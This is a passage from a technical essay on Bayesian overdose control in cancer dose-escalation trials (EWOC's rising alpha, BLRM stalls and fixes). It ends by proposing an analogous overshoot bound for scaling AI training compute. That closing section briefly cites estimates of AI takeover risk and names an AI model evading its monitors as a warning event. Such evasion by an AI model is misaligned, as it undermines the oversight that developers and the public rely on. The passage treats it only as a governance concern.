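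αₙ₊₁ = min(0.50, α_min + (0.50 − α_min) × m/S)

Here m is the number of patients without a DLT so far, leaving out the first, and S is the number of such patients needed before α reaches 0.50. To choose S, the investigators decide when they want α to reach 0.50 on average. If that is halfway through the trial, N/2 − 1 patients after the first will have had results by then, and about a share 1 − θ of them will have had no DLT:

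S = (N/2 − 1)(1 − θ)

For 40 patients and θ = 1/3, S is 19 × 2/3, or about 12.7. α rises faster than under the hybrid design if the drug causes DLTs at a rate below the target, and more slowly if the rate is above it.

The table applies the four schedules to the sequence of DLTs in Wheeler's simulated 5-FU trial, where the first ten patients had none. In a real trial, each schedule would give different doses and might produce different results. Escalation in the absence of toxicity starts at 0.10 and the other three start at 0.25.

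| Patient | Did the previous patient have a DLT? | Steps of 0.05 from patient 10 | Hybrid | Escalation in the absence of toxicity | Toxicity-dependent bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 6 | No | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | No | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 11 | No | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 12 | Yes | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 13 | No | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
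| 14 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 21 | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A low starting bound does not guarantee a cautious trial. Escalation in the absence of toxicity starts with the strictest bound, but after this run of good results it is the first to reach 0.50.

Relaxing the bound also increases the expected number of overdoses. With α fixed at 0.25 and continuous doses, the model predicts about 10 overdoses among 40 patients. It predicts 17 with either the steps of 0.05 or the hybrid design starting at 0.25. Many of the additional overdoses should be small because they come after the posterior distribution has narrowed, but the R115777 trial shows that it may not narrow by much.

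### A higher dose straight after a DLT

With a fixed α, EWOC never raises the dose right after a DLT, except possibly after the first patient. A rising α removes this guarantee. Let xₙ be the dose that patient n received, and let Πₙ(xₙ) be the probability, after that patient's result, that this dose was an overdose. The next dose is higher than xₙ exactly when

αₙ₊₁ > Πₙ(xₙ)

A DLT raises Πₙ(xₙ) above the old α, but a larger increase in α outweighs this and the dose goes up.

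Wheeler proved that after almost any DLT, a large enough increase in α can give the next patient a higher dose than the patient who just had the DLT. This holds as long as the posterior distribution still leaves some chance that the MTD is above the last dose. The practical concern is how large the increase in α has to be.

Patient 30 in his simulated trial received 245 mg/m² and had a DLT. This raised the probability that 245 mg/m² was an overdose from 25% to between 29% and 30%. Because α stayed at 0.25, patient 31 received 237 mg/m². If the investigators had raised α to 0.30, patient 31 would have received more than 245 mg/m². A single DLT early in the trial raises the probability of overdose much more. A DLT in the second patient would have raised the probability that 211 mg/m² was an overdose from 25% to almost 50%, and no schedule in the table raises α close to 0.50 by the third patient.

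Wheeler then simulated 100 trials for each of six set-ups, keeping α at 0.25 and calculating after each patient how high α would have to be for the dose to rise after a DLT. With a continuous range of doses, the required α at patient 40 averaged 0.32, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 0.36. Increases of 0.04 or 0.05, which real trials have used, can therefore be enough to raise the dose after a DLT, although the average increase needed at patient 40 was 0.07.

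The problem appears earlier when the prior distributions are strong, because each new result then changes the posterior distribution less. When the priors carried as much weight as data from ten patients, the required α averaged 0.30 as early as patient 10. With only six dose levels, α usually had to increase more, but the consequences were worse because the smallest possible dose change was 57 mg/m².

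Bartroff and Lai had already noticed slight incoherence in their own simulations with a rising α, and their restriction on the next dose would prevent it. Wheeler recommends restricting α instead, raising it only after a patient without a DLT. The proof of coherence for a fixed α then applies after every DLT, because α stays the same for the next patient. After a patient without a DLT, the result and the increase in α both push the dose up.

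The remedies lead to different doses. If the plan was to raise α to 0.30 after patient 30, Bartroff and Lai's restriction would give patient 31 the same 245 mg/m² that had just caused a DLT, while holding α at 0.25 would give 237 mg/m².

However, holding α fixed is not enough in a trial with a step cap. If the cap has kept a dose well below the α-quantile, the probability that this dose is an overdose is well below α, and one DLT may not raise it to α. The recommended dose would then increase despite the fixed α, so such a trial also needs an explicit ban on increases right after a DLT.

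### How often it happens

Wheeler and colleagues measured how often these incoherent increases occurred in their 2017 simulations of the 5-FU trial. They used ten true dose-toxicity curves, with MTDs between 165 and 400 mg/m² and DLT rates at the lowest dose from 0.1% to 30%. They ran every design in 1,000 trials per curve, first with continuous doses and then with six levels 50 mg/m² apart.

With continuous doses, raising α in steps of 0.05 led to an incoherent dose increase 0.10% to 0.42% of the time. Since α rises five times in each trial, this amounts to 5 to 21 incoherent increases per 1,000 trials. The hybrid design, which uses smaller steps, had 2 to 14. The percentages include rises in α after a patient without a DLT, when incoherence was impossible. Counting only the rises that followed a DLT would make the rates about three times as high, but still little more than 1% at most.

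The incoherent increases averaged 3.5 mg/m², and none exceeded 11 mg/m². With six dose levels, they were larger but much rarer. The reported percentages correspond to five such increases, each of 50 mg/m², in 30,000 simulated trials.

These low numbers are compatible with Wheeler's finding that a rise of 0.04 or 0.05 can be enough. In his worked example, a rise that small was enough only from about patient 24 onwards, but the steps of 0.05 are complete by patient 14. At patients 9 to 13, α would have had to rise by 0.09 to 0.11. The 2017 simulations did not test a trial with strong priors, which would have less of this protection.

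Some later designs still raise α regardless of the last result. *A Bayesian seamless phase I-II trial design with two stages* (2018) describes a design for drug combinations that raises α from 0.25 to 0.50 in fixed steps over the first half of its first stage. In *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024) describe a trial of the drug DZ-002 in up to 20 patients, at doses from 0.8 to 15 mg/kg. α starts at 0.10 and rises by 0.05 every time the investigators calculate a new dose. The paper lists coherence among the design's properties, but coherence is guaranteed only while α stays constant, which in this trial happens only after α reaches 0.50.

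The DZ-002 trial also protects patients by limiting each dose increase to 20% of the dose range, and the FDA does not allow the dose to more than double. The doubling limit affects the second patient's dose. If the first patient has no side effect of grade 2 or worse, the second receives 1.6 mg/kg, although the model recommends much more. If the second patient then has a DLT, the third receives 1.0 mg/kg.

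### What a rising α gains

In the simulations by Wheeler and colleagues, raising α mainly improved the final estimate. With six dose levels, the designs with a rising α scored at least 0.90 out of 1 on the accuracy index for five of the ten curves, compared with three for EWOC with a fixed α. With continuous doses, the gain in accuracy was smaller, and fixed-α EWOC scored about as well as the other designs unless the investigators named the median as the MTD. Whether or not they used the median, its typical error was larger than theirs on every curve but one.

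The two coherent schedules, which wait for a patient without a DLT before relaxing the bound, had about the same accuracy, bias and number of DLTs as the other two. With six levels and a starting α of 0.25, the hybrid gave the MTD to between 0.2% and 1% more patients than the toxicity-dependent bound did on the eight curves where the MTD was above the lowest dose. The starting α also had little effect on the number of patients treated close to the MTD. Starting at 0.10 instead of 0.25 mostly gave more patients the weakest doses and slightly reduced the number of DLTs.

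In Mozgunov and Jaki's comparison, which used the same ten curves with six dose levels, a fixed α had low accuracy largely because it underestimated the MTD on three curves where the MTD was 300 or 350 mg/m². Raising α in steps of 0.05 was more accurate but caused nearly 13 DLTs per trial.

Their results also suggest that investigators can improve accuracy without becoming less cautious as the trial goes on. Mozgunov and Jaki's own criterion, with its asymmetry fixed at a = 0.25, matched the accuracy of the toxicity-dependent bound with about one fewer DLT per trial. A much simpler change to the CRM, allowing only doses with an estimated DLT risk below the target, did the same. Both designs used a simpler curve than the EWOC designs, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of changing α.

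### Where a fixed α does better

In the simulations by Wheeler and colleagues, fixing α at 0.25 resulted in the fewest DLTs on average and, with six dose levels, the fewest overdosed patients. It also resulted in the fewest patients treated at the MTD on eight of the ten dose-toxicity curves.

The exceptions were the two curves on which the lowest dose was the MTD. A fixed α gave the MTD to 66% and 40% of patients on these curves, more than any other design. Every dose above the lowest is an overdose on these curves, so increasing the dose slowly has no disadvantage. One of the two curves was also very flat, with a DLT rate of 31% at the lowest dose and 57% at the highest. A trial on such a curve produces little evidence of where the MTD lies. With continuous doses, a fixed α also gave better final estimates on flat curves.

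The DZ-002 simulations suggest the same, although Tighiouart and Rogatko did not run a fixed-α version for comparison. More than a fifth of the trials had a DLT rate over ten percentage points above the target when the true MTD was 4.53 mg/kg, in the lower part of the range, but none did when it was 14.02 mg/kg.

A fixed α also worked well for patients when the model was wrong. Wheeler and colleagues tested two true curves that were not logistic, both with an MTD of 250 mg/m². With continuous doses, fixed-α EWOC treated the second-highest share of patients close to the MTD and the lowest share above it. Its final recommendations were again weaker. With six dose levels, it selected the true MTD less often than any design with a rising α, whichever estimate the investigators used.

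## The 25% rule in current trials and why it can stall

Many current trials control overdosing with the Bayesian logistic regression model (BLRM) rather than EWOC's quantile rule. Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer (2008) proposed the BLRM in *Critical aspects of the Bayesian approach to phase I cancer trials*. *Informing the Borrowing Process for Dose‐Finding Trials* (2025) calls it the predominant model in the recent dose-finding literature. It has also spread beyond cancer, and *An evaluation of designs for Phase I/IIa dose-finding studies in Tuberculosis* (2026) describes a trial of the drug BTZ-043 whose original design used it.

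Under the usual 25% rule, patients may receive only doses with less than a 25% probability of being too toxic. This limits overdoses, but it can keep a trial at a low dose that has caused no DLTs.

### A filter, then a choice

The investigators fix a list of doses in advance and treat patients in small groups, often of three. The model is

logit P(DLT | dose = d) = log q + b × log(d/d*)

Here d* is a reference dose, q is the odds of a DLT at that dose, and b is a positive number that sets how steeply toxicity rises. Unlike EWOC's original curve, this one uses the logarithm of the dose, so doubling the dose multiplies the odds of a DLT by 2ᵇ. *Phase I dose-escalation oncology trials with sequential multiple schedules* sets d* at the expected MTD and centres the prior for q on odds of 1/2, a DLT risk of one in three.

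After each group, a computer updates the distribution of q and b and works out how likely the DLT risk at each dose is to fall in each of three ranges. A common choice counts a risk below 0.16 as underdosing, 0.16 to 0.33 as on target, and anything above 0.33 as overdosing. The investigators then take two steps:

1. They exclude every dose that has a 25% or higher probability of a DLT risk above 0.33.
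2. Among the remaining doses, they choose the one most likely to be on target.

If no dose passes the first step, the trial stops.

The first step is EWOC's bound in another form. Because toxicity rises with dose, the DLT risk at dose d exceeds 0.33 exactly when the dose that produces a risk of 0.33 lies below d. If γ is that dose,

P(DLT risk at d > 0.33 | data) = P(γ < d | data)

With the same curve and prior, the highest dose that passes the 25% rule is therefore the EWOC dose for θ = 0.33 and α = 0.25, rounded down to the nearest dose on the trial's list. Zhang, Chiang and Wang (2021) point out in *Improving the Performance of Bayesian Logistic Regression Model with Overdose Control* that people often mistake the upper end of the target range for the target. The target usually lies inside the range, for example at 0.25. A dose with a true risk of 0.30 is then above the target but does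 not count as an overdose.

The two methods differ in the second step. EWOC gives the highest dose that the bound allows, while the BLRM may choose a lower one. *Guiding Oncology Dose-Escalation Trials* (Bean, Weber and Widmer, 2025), a guide to the software package OncoBayes2, gives an example with a trial of two drugs, A and B. After one set of good results, 4.5 mg of A with 800 mg of B has an overdose probability of 0.18, so it passes the filter. But its probability of being on target is 0.36, compared with 0.37 for 3 mg of A with the same amount of B, so the BLRM's rule favours the lower combination.

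The second step counts underdosing as a miss, but it can only choose among the doses that pass the filter. If the next dose has an overdose probability slightly above 25%, the trial cannot escalate to it, however strong the evidence that the current dose is too weak. EWOC's loss function, by contrast, weighs the risk of overdosing against the risk of underdosing.

A sharp cutoff also makes some decisions depend on very small differences. In the tables by Bean and colleagues, an overdose probability that rounds to 0.25 appears once as allowed and once as excluded. The software estimates these probabilities from random samples of the posterior distribution, so chance variation can change whether a dose close to the limit is allowed. It warns the user when this could happen, and the user can draw more samples to reduce the variation.

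### The rule in two trials

*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (Burnett, Mozgunov and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of ceritinib that Nishio and colleagues ran in patients with lung cancer and other tumours. They gave each new patient the largest dose with a probability below 25% that the DLT risk exceeded 33%. This version leaves out the second step that follows the 25% filter. Of the 19 patients, three received 300 mg, six received 450 mg, four received 600 mg and six received 750 mg. One patient at 600 mg and one at 750 mg had a DLT.

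The investigators chose 750 mg as the MTD. The probability that its DLT risk exceeded 33% was 7.3%, well below the 25% limit. The limit did not keep this trial from reaching doses that helped patients. Ten of the 19 patients had a partial response, although the trial was not designed to measure whether the drug worked.

*A phase 1 study of PF-07260437* (Yan, Cruz-Correa and colleagues, 2026) reports the first trial in people of an antibody that binds both to tumour cells and to the immune system's T cells. The investigators gave a dose to new patients only if its overdose risk was below 25%. The dose could at most triple at each step, and the investigators could lower this limit to a doubling after a DLT or after two significant treatment-related side effects of grade 2 or worse. They also used laboratory results, drug levels in the blood and other evidence to choose among the doses the model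 allowed.

The trial started at 100 µg every two weeks and went up to 300 and then 500 µg. At 500 µg, one patient had a severe immune reaction that counted as a DLT, so later groups received one or two smaller priming doses before the full dose, which reached 1,600 µg. Of the 30 patients, 20 could be assessed for DLTs, and four of them had one. The trial did not reach an MTD. No patient's tumour responded, and the sponsor ended the trial in 2023 after weighing the drug's safety, effectiveness and behaviour in the body. A rule based only on DLTs could not have shown whether a higher dose was worth trying.

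### Twelve patients without a DLT

Zhang and colleagues set out to explain why the BLRM had been called "excessively conservative" in earlier comparisons. Their example is an invented trial with seven doses, in which three patients have been treated at each of the first four doses, with no DLTs. The table shows the model's probabilities at that point.

| Dose (mg) | Patients | DLTs | Underdosing | On target | Overdosing |
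|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 0 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| 25 | 3 | 0 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 50 | 3 | 0 | 0.972 | 0.027 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 3 | 0 | 0.777 | 0.186 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 0 | – | 0.510 | 0.200 | 0.290 |
| 400 | 0 | – | 0.344 | 0.190 | 0.467 |
| 800 | 0 | – | 0.239 | 0.167 | 0.595 |

200 mg is the most likely of the seven doses to be on target, but its overdose probability is 0.290, so the filter excludes it. The next three patients receive 100 mg again, a dose with a 78% probability of being too weak.

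EWOC would have escalated. If any dose were available, it would choose its quantile, roughly 180 mg. Even on this fixed list, its expected loss is lower at 200 mg than at 100 mg. The overdose probability is 0.037 at 100 mg and passes 0.25 only near 200 mg, so most of the increase in dose lowers the expected loss. The filter causes the stall because it uses only the overdose probability at 200 mg.

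The high overdose probability comes from the prior distribution. Zhang and colleagues do not state the prior behind this example, but their simulation prior gives a similar figure at 200 mg, about 0.30. This prior is very wide. At the reference dose of 100 mg, its 95% interval for the DLT risk runs from 1% to 96%. For the steepness b, the interval runs from 0.14 to 7.1, so doubling the dose might raise the odds of a DLT by a tenth or multiply them by more than a hundred. Before any patient is treated, the prior gives 200 mg a 68% probability of being an overdose.

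Twelve good results rule out most curves with a high risk at 100 mg, but they give little information about higher doses. If b is 1, so that doubling the dose doubles the odds of a DLT, the probability that 200 mg is an overdose is now 12%. It is 55% if b is 2.7 and 84% if b is 4.5. The good results also make steep curves slightly more plausible, because for a given risk at 100 mg, a steeper curve has less toxicity at lower doses. The probability that b exceeds 1 rises from 50% to about 59%. Much of the 0.290 therefore comes from steep curves that the prior allowed and the results could not exclude.

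The stall may be short. By the same calculation, if three more patients took 100 mg without a DLT, the overdose probability at 200 mg would fall to about 0.22 and the trial could escalate. The delay would mean giving those three patients a dose that is probably ineffective. It would matter more if it recurred at several dose levels, or if the trial could enrol few more patients.

Data from outside the trial can also narrow the distribution. In one example, Bean and colleagues add the results of 23 more patients who took drug A alone, only two of whom had a DLT. With these results included, the filter allows a higher dose of drug B alongside 6 mg of A.

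### Smaller steps

Frankel, Garrett‐Mayer and Krailo (2022), in *Explicit underdose control based on toxicity*, reply that the example may overstate the problem. The step from 100 to 200 mg doubles the dose, which they say is very uncommon between the fourth and fifth levels of a 3+3 trial. They suggest that the filter's result may reflect a flaw in the list of doses, and ask whether the filter would have allowed an increase of 40%. With the prior from the simulations, it would have, because the overdose probability at 140 mg is about 0.17, below the 25% limit.

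However, trials that use the BLRM do sometimes double the dose at this stage. *BI 905711, a TRAILR2/CDH17 Bispecific Antibody, Alone or with Chemotherapy* (2026) reports a trial with eight dose levels, guided by a BLRM with overdose control. The dose doubled from 0.6 mg/kg at the fourth level to 1.2 at the fifth, and doubled again to 2.4 at the sixth. The last two steps were smaller, to 3.6 and then 4.8 mg/kg.

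Because the BLRM fits a curve, investigators can use it to assess a dose that was not on the original list. *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* (Liao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a real antibody trial. One of five patients at the fifth dose level and two of six at the sixth had a DLT. The BLRM led to a dose between these levels, while the 3+3 rule would have gone back to the fifth. Two other designs, which judge each level by its own results, would have kept treating patients at the sixth.

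An intermediate dose could also end a stall, but it has to be practical to prepare and give. Choosing one is harder when a trial combines two drugs, because the investigators can change either dose. *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* (2026) develops a method for such trials.

### Four rules that count underdosing

Zhang and colleagues would keep the planned doses and change the rule. They propose four additional tests, and a trial would use one of them. If the test succeeds, the dose goes up one level even if the filter would exclude the higher dose. If it fails, the ordinary BLRM rule applies.

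In the table, U and O are the probabilities of underdosing and overdosing at the current dose, O₊ is the probability of overdosing at the next dose, and r is the next dose divided by the current one. The last column uses the stalled trial, in which r is 2.

| Test | Go up one level if | In the stalled trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 × U > 0.75 × O | 0.194 > 0.028 |
| 2 | U > r × O₊ | 0.777 > 0.580 |
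| 3 | 0.25 × U/0.16 > 0.75 × O/0.67 | 1.21 > 0.04 |
| 4 | U/0.16 > r × O₊/0.67 | 4.86 > 0.87 |

All four tests would end the stall, but they leave different amounts of protection. Test 1 uses EWOC's loss ratio, requiring underdosing to be more than three times as likely as overdosing. It is based only on the current dose, so it can allow a step to a dose that is probably too toxic. Test 2 also includes the next dose and becomes stricter as the step gets larger.

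Tests 3 and 4 divide each probability by the width of its range, which is 0.16 for underdosing and 0.67 for overdosing. This greatly favours escalation. Test 3 in effect requires U to exceed 0.72 × O, so the dose can rise even when overdosing is more likely than underdosing. The test therefore counts underdosing about 1.4 times as heavily as overdosing, although its 0.25 and 0.75 look like EWOC's weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the division may trigger escalation too often.

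They simulated 1,000 trials for each design on three true curves, with the same seven doses, groups of three and at most 45 patients. The target was 0.25. They chose a dose as the MTD only if the model recommended staying at it, at least six patients had taken it, and its probability of being on target was at least 0.5. The filter's limit was 0.30 instead of 0.25, so the version of the original design they simulated would not have stalled in their own example.

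The next table gives results for two of the curves. On the S-shaped curve the MTD is 200 mg, which causes DLTs in 23% of patients, while 100 mg causes them in 5%. On the steep curve the MTD is 100 mg, which causes DLTs in 29% of patients, while 200 mg causes them in 48%.

| Design | S-shaped: trials that found the MTD | S-shaped: patients above the MTD, per trial | Steep: trials that found the MTD | Steep: patients above the MTD, per trial |
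|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BLRM | 56% | 2.6 | 32% | 0.8 |
| With test 1 | 75% | 4.0 | 47% | 2.7 |
| With test 2 | 62% | 2.7 | 35% | 1.2 |
| With test 3 | 74% | 4.7 | 46% | 4.2 |
| With test 4 | 74% | 4.6 | 46% | 4.0 |

Much of the improvement comes from trials that would otherwise have been inconclusive. On the S-shaped curve, 34.5% of trials under the original design treated all 45 patients without identifying an MTD, compared with 13.7% under test 1. The original design also treated an average of 14 patients at 100 mg, far below the target, while test 1 treated eight at that dose.

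Every test improved accuracy but also led to more overdoses, especially on the steep curve. Test 1 more than tripled the number of patients above the MTD on that curve, and test 3 raised it fivefold. The share of all patients who had a DLT rose less, from 18% to between 18% and 23%, and stayed below the target of 25%. Test 2, which checks the next dose without dividing by the widths, added the fewest overdoses and improved accuracy the least.

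None of the tests reduced the number of trials stopped by mistake. On the steep curve, each of the five designs stopped 5% of trials because every dose seemed too toxic, although the lowest dose caused DLTs in only 2.5% of patients.

The gains were smaller when Zhang and colleagues drew 1,000 random curves by each of two methods. With the target range from 0.16 to 0.33, the original BLRM found the MTD in 45% of trials for the first set of curves and 43% for the second. The new designs found it in 47% to 54% of trials for the first set and 44% to 52% for the second. Neither method used the actual doses in milligrams, so the logistic curve often fitted the random curves poorly.

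### Raising the limit

A simpler fix is to raise the cutoff. *Optimization of EWOC principle in BLRM design for phase 1 oncology trials* (Guo, Kent and colleagues, 2024) recommends a cutoff between 0.3 and 0.4. It reports that this makes a trial more likely to find the MTD with little added risk of overdosing, and that the BLRM then performs about as well as several competing designs. In EWOC's loss function, the change lowers the penalty for an overdose from three times that for an underdose to between 2.3 and 1.5 times.

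A cutoff of 0.30 would allow 200 mg in the stalled trial, and even 0.40 would exclude 400 mg. But in simulations by Zhang and colleagues, the original design already had a limit of 0.30 and often failed to name an MTD on the S-shaped curve. Raising the cutoff only to 0.30, the bottom of the recommended range, may therefore not solve the problem, although the strict conditions for naming an MTD also contributed to those failures.

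Unlike a rising α, a higher cutoff also weakens protection at the start of the trial, which makes a step cap more important.

*On the Relative Conservativeness of Bayesian Logistic Regression Method* (Yang, Cheng and Lin, 2024) suggests a dose-switching rule in response to the criticism of the BLRM. An earlier design by Lin and Yin has such a rule. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, when there is overwhelming evidence that a dose is the MTD, the next patient receives that dose even if it fails the overdose limit. This rule would not have ended the stall in the example, where no dose had more than a 20% probability of being on target.

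### Whether the rule is too cautious

Clinicians often complain instead that the BLRM is less conservative than rule-based designs such as the 3+3, according to *Enhancing Dose Selection in Phase I Cancer Trials* (Nizzardo, Genetti and Pergher, 2024).

Both complaints can be right, depending on the results. After no DLTs in three patients at 100 mg, the 3+3 rule raises the dose to 200 mg, while the BLRM may keep it at 100 mg. After two DLTs in six patients, the 3+3 rule lowers the dose by a full level, whereas in the antibody trial the BLRM lowered it only part of the way to the previous level. Like standard EWOC, the BLRM leaves out side effects too mild to count as DLTs. Nizzardo and colleagues extend the model so that these milder side effects also make it more cautious.

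*On Inclusion of Covariates in Model Based Dose Finding Clinical Trial Designs* (2025) uses simulations to compare the BLRM with four methods that also use patients' characteristics. When those characteristics had no effect on toxicity, the BLRM gave an average of 48% of patients the right dose during the trial and 21% an overdose, the best results of the five on both measures. These results do not suggest that the BLRM avoids overdoses by giving fewer patients the right dose. However, all five methods are closely related, so the comparison does not settle how the BLRM performs against less similar designs.

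*Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* (2025) extends the BLRM to trials that test a drug alone and in combination at the same time, and compares it with a form of the CRM. The CRM design recommended excessively toxic doses far more often than the BLRM. The two designs chose doses in the target range about equally often, so the BLRM's caution did not make it less accurate in that setting.

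The example of drugs A and B also shows that a dose can pass the filter and still prove dangerous. Before anyone had taken the combination, the model estimated a 0.20 probability that 3 mg of A with 800 mg of B would be an overdose. In a parallel trial, five of the seven patients who took those doses had a DLT.

The paper by Zhang and colleagues drew several responses in *Statistics in Medicine* in November 2022, including a commentary by Iasonos and Wheeler, and Zhang and colleagues answered them in a rejoinder. In their response, Frankel and colleagues question whether a statistical rule should prevent underdosing at all. They describe the BLRM as "proscriptive, not prescriptive", because it sets limits and leaves doctors to choose within them. If doctors prefer not to raise the dose after looking at all the evidence, a formula that overrides their decision may add nothing. However, doctors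 can stay at 100 mg when the model would allow 200 mg, but they cannot give 200 mg when the filter excludes it.

They object more fundamentally that underdosing harms patients only if a higher dose works better, which a phase I trial usually cannot confirm. The FDA's Project Optimus questions the assumption that the MTD offers the best balance of benefit and harm, and Frankel and colleagues know of no clinical data that support any particular target DLT rate. They see a place for underdose control mainly in short treatments that aim to cure. They report that Neuenschwander now prefers to specify a range of acceptable toxicity, for example 0 to 15%, depending on the clinical setting.

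They ask whether a range of 0 to 33% would be as reasonable as 16 to 33%. With that range, no dose could be too weak, and staying at 100 mg would not count as a failure. But the BLRM's second step would then stop working, because the lowest dose is always the most likely to have a DLT risk below 33%. The model could still exclude doses, but investigators would have to choose among the rest using other evidence, such as signs of biological activity and how many treatment cycles patients can tolerate.

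## What an overshoot bound for the next AI training step would say

AI developers face a choice that resembles dose escalation. They make a model more capable largely by using more computation to train it, and at some level of capability it may pose a risk that society would not accept. Nobody knows how much computation would produce that level. An overshoot bound would limit the probability that the next training step exceeds that level.

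Nobody appears to have proposed dose escalation, or a limit on the probability of overshoot, as a rule for AI training. The rule below, which applies EWOC's bound to AI, is new and has no record of use, though parts of it exist in other proposals.

### The nearest proposals

The closest proposal to such a bound is an option in *How to pace the US frontier*, which lists ideas from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for slowing the leading American AI companies. Outside assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an irreversible AI takeover, and the government would cap that risk, for example at 1% per company per month. The 1% comes from rough guesses. The group supposes that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of takeover. Regulation might cut that chance to about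 40%, spread over three companies. Such a cap limits the probability of takeover itself, whereas an overshoot bound limits the probability of entering a region where the risk is too high.

Other proposals limit the speed of development. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) suggests that a developer work out how fast it could improve its AI while staying safe under its current procedures, and commit not to go faster. The developer could exceed that limit if keeping to it would leave it behind a clearly less cautious competitor.

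*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) gives such limits a mathematical basis. In its model, a firm decides in each period how far to scale up a technology, and it cannot scale back down. Both scaling up and waiting reveal information about the dangers. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately, and the firm may care less about harm than society does, or gain more from success. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a hard cap for each period, which the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case outcome. This supports the general form of an overshoot bound, but not any particular α. Their cap follows the path the regulator would choose to maximise expected benefit, so the probability of overshoot can differ between steps.

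A third group of proposals caps computation directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations, according to its *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation* would raise a common ceiling in stages, evaluating all submitted models before each increase. Neither proposal uses a forecast of where the danger lies to set the size of a step.

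### The rule and its terms

Let s be the size of the next step, r the level of risk that society accepts, and α the highest accepted probability of exceeding it. The developer may take the largest step s for which

P(risk after s > r | evidence) ≤ α

If risk always rises with scale, it reaches r at a single threshold T. The largest permitted step is then the α-quantile of the posterior distribution of T, as in EWOC.

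| In a dose-finding trial | In AI training |
|---|---|
| Dose | Effective compute: training computation, adjusted for better algorithms and later stages of training |
| DLT | A serious warning event that assessors define in advance, such as a model evading its monitors in a test |
| Target toxicity rate θ | Accepted risk r |
| MTD | The effective compute at which the risk reaches r |
| Patient | One training step and the model it produces, although the people at risk may be everyone |

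Raw training compute is the easiest "dose" to measure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends it only as an initial filter, because it is a very imperfect proxy for risk, and considers a model's capabilities a better proxy. But a developer can only choose the inputs and predict the resulting capabilities, whereas a doctor sets the dose directly.

Better algorithms complicate the measurement because they produce a stronger model from the same hardware. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu that algorithmic progress doubles effective compute about every nine months, or multiplies it by 2.5 in a year. Forethought's main concern is AI that triples the usual pace of software progress. If the computation needed for a given capability had been halving every year, it would then halve every four months. Effective compute would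 grow eightfold in a year on the same chips, and a limit on raw compute would not count any of that growth.

The limit must also cover computation outside the main training run. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) could still treat fine-tuning, the adjustment of a model after its main training, as a small addition. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) described companies turning to methods that let a model reason at length when it answers. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, can also add capability after the main run. A usable measure of the dose would have to convert all of these into one unit, and that conversion would be uncertain.

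The accepted risk r raises a different problem, because a catastrophe that can happen only once has no frequency to measure. Investigators can in principle count the patients who have a DLT at a given dose, but nobody could check a claim that "the true risk" of catastrophe is above or below 0.1%. Someone uncertain about the risk could average the possible values into one probability of catastrophe, which is the quantity the AI Futures Project would cap.

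The overshoot bound keeps a separate meaning if T marks an observable capability, such as carrying out a major cyberattack without help. Assessors would agree beforehand that, with the current safeguards, a model with this capability exceeds r. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a similar arrangement, in which designers choose capability thresholds and safety measures that keep the estimated risk below a set level. If h is the average chance of catastrophe after an overshoot, then

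P(catastrophe) ≤ α × h + (1 − α) × r

With r = 0.1% and h = 10%, a bound of α = 0.25 allows a 2.6% chance of catastrophe, while α = 0.01 allows 0.2%. If every overshoot ended in catastrophe, even α = 0.01 would allow 1.1%.

As in EWOC, the choice of α implies how much worse an overshoot is than an undershoot of the same size, and at α = 0.01 it is 99 times worse. This is a value judgement in which developers have a commercial interest. The think tank CFG found that in nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk and companies must show that they meet it. In the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), 166 experts generally agreed that several groups should set AI thresholds together, rather than companies or governments alone. Whoever sets α should not also produce the forecast of T, because someone who wants a larger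 step could then adjust whichever number is easier to defend.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that forecasters put the threshold 1.0 order of magnitude ahead, which means at ten times the present effective compute. They describe their uncertainty with a normal distribution that has a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The 0.25-quantile of a normal distribution lies 0.674 standard deviations below its mean, so the permitted step is

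1.0 − 0.674 × 0.5 = 0.66 orders of magnitude

or 4.6 times the present compute. The table gives the permitted multiple for three values of α. The third column assumes that tests have proved that the present model is below the threshold, and the last assumes a better forecast with half the uncertainty.

| α | Standard deviation 0.5 | The same, after conclusive tests | Standard deviation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
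| 0.25 | 4.6 | 4.9 | 6.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | No step | 1.2 | 2.6 |

Under the original forecast, there is a 2.3% chance that the present model has already passed the threshold. This exceeds α = 0.01, so the bound permits no further step. Conclusive tests showing that the model has not passed the threshold would permit about 1.2 times the present compute, while halving the forecast's uncertainty instead would permit 2.6 times.

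Real tests are rarely conclusive. If a test would miss 20% of models past the threshold, a pass lowers the chance that the present model is already past it from 2.3% to about 0.5%, and α = 0.01 permits 1.1 times the present compute. If the test would miss half of them, the chance after a pass is still 1.2%, which exceeds α, so the developer is not permitted to proceed.

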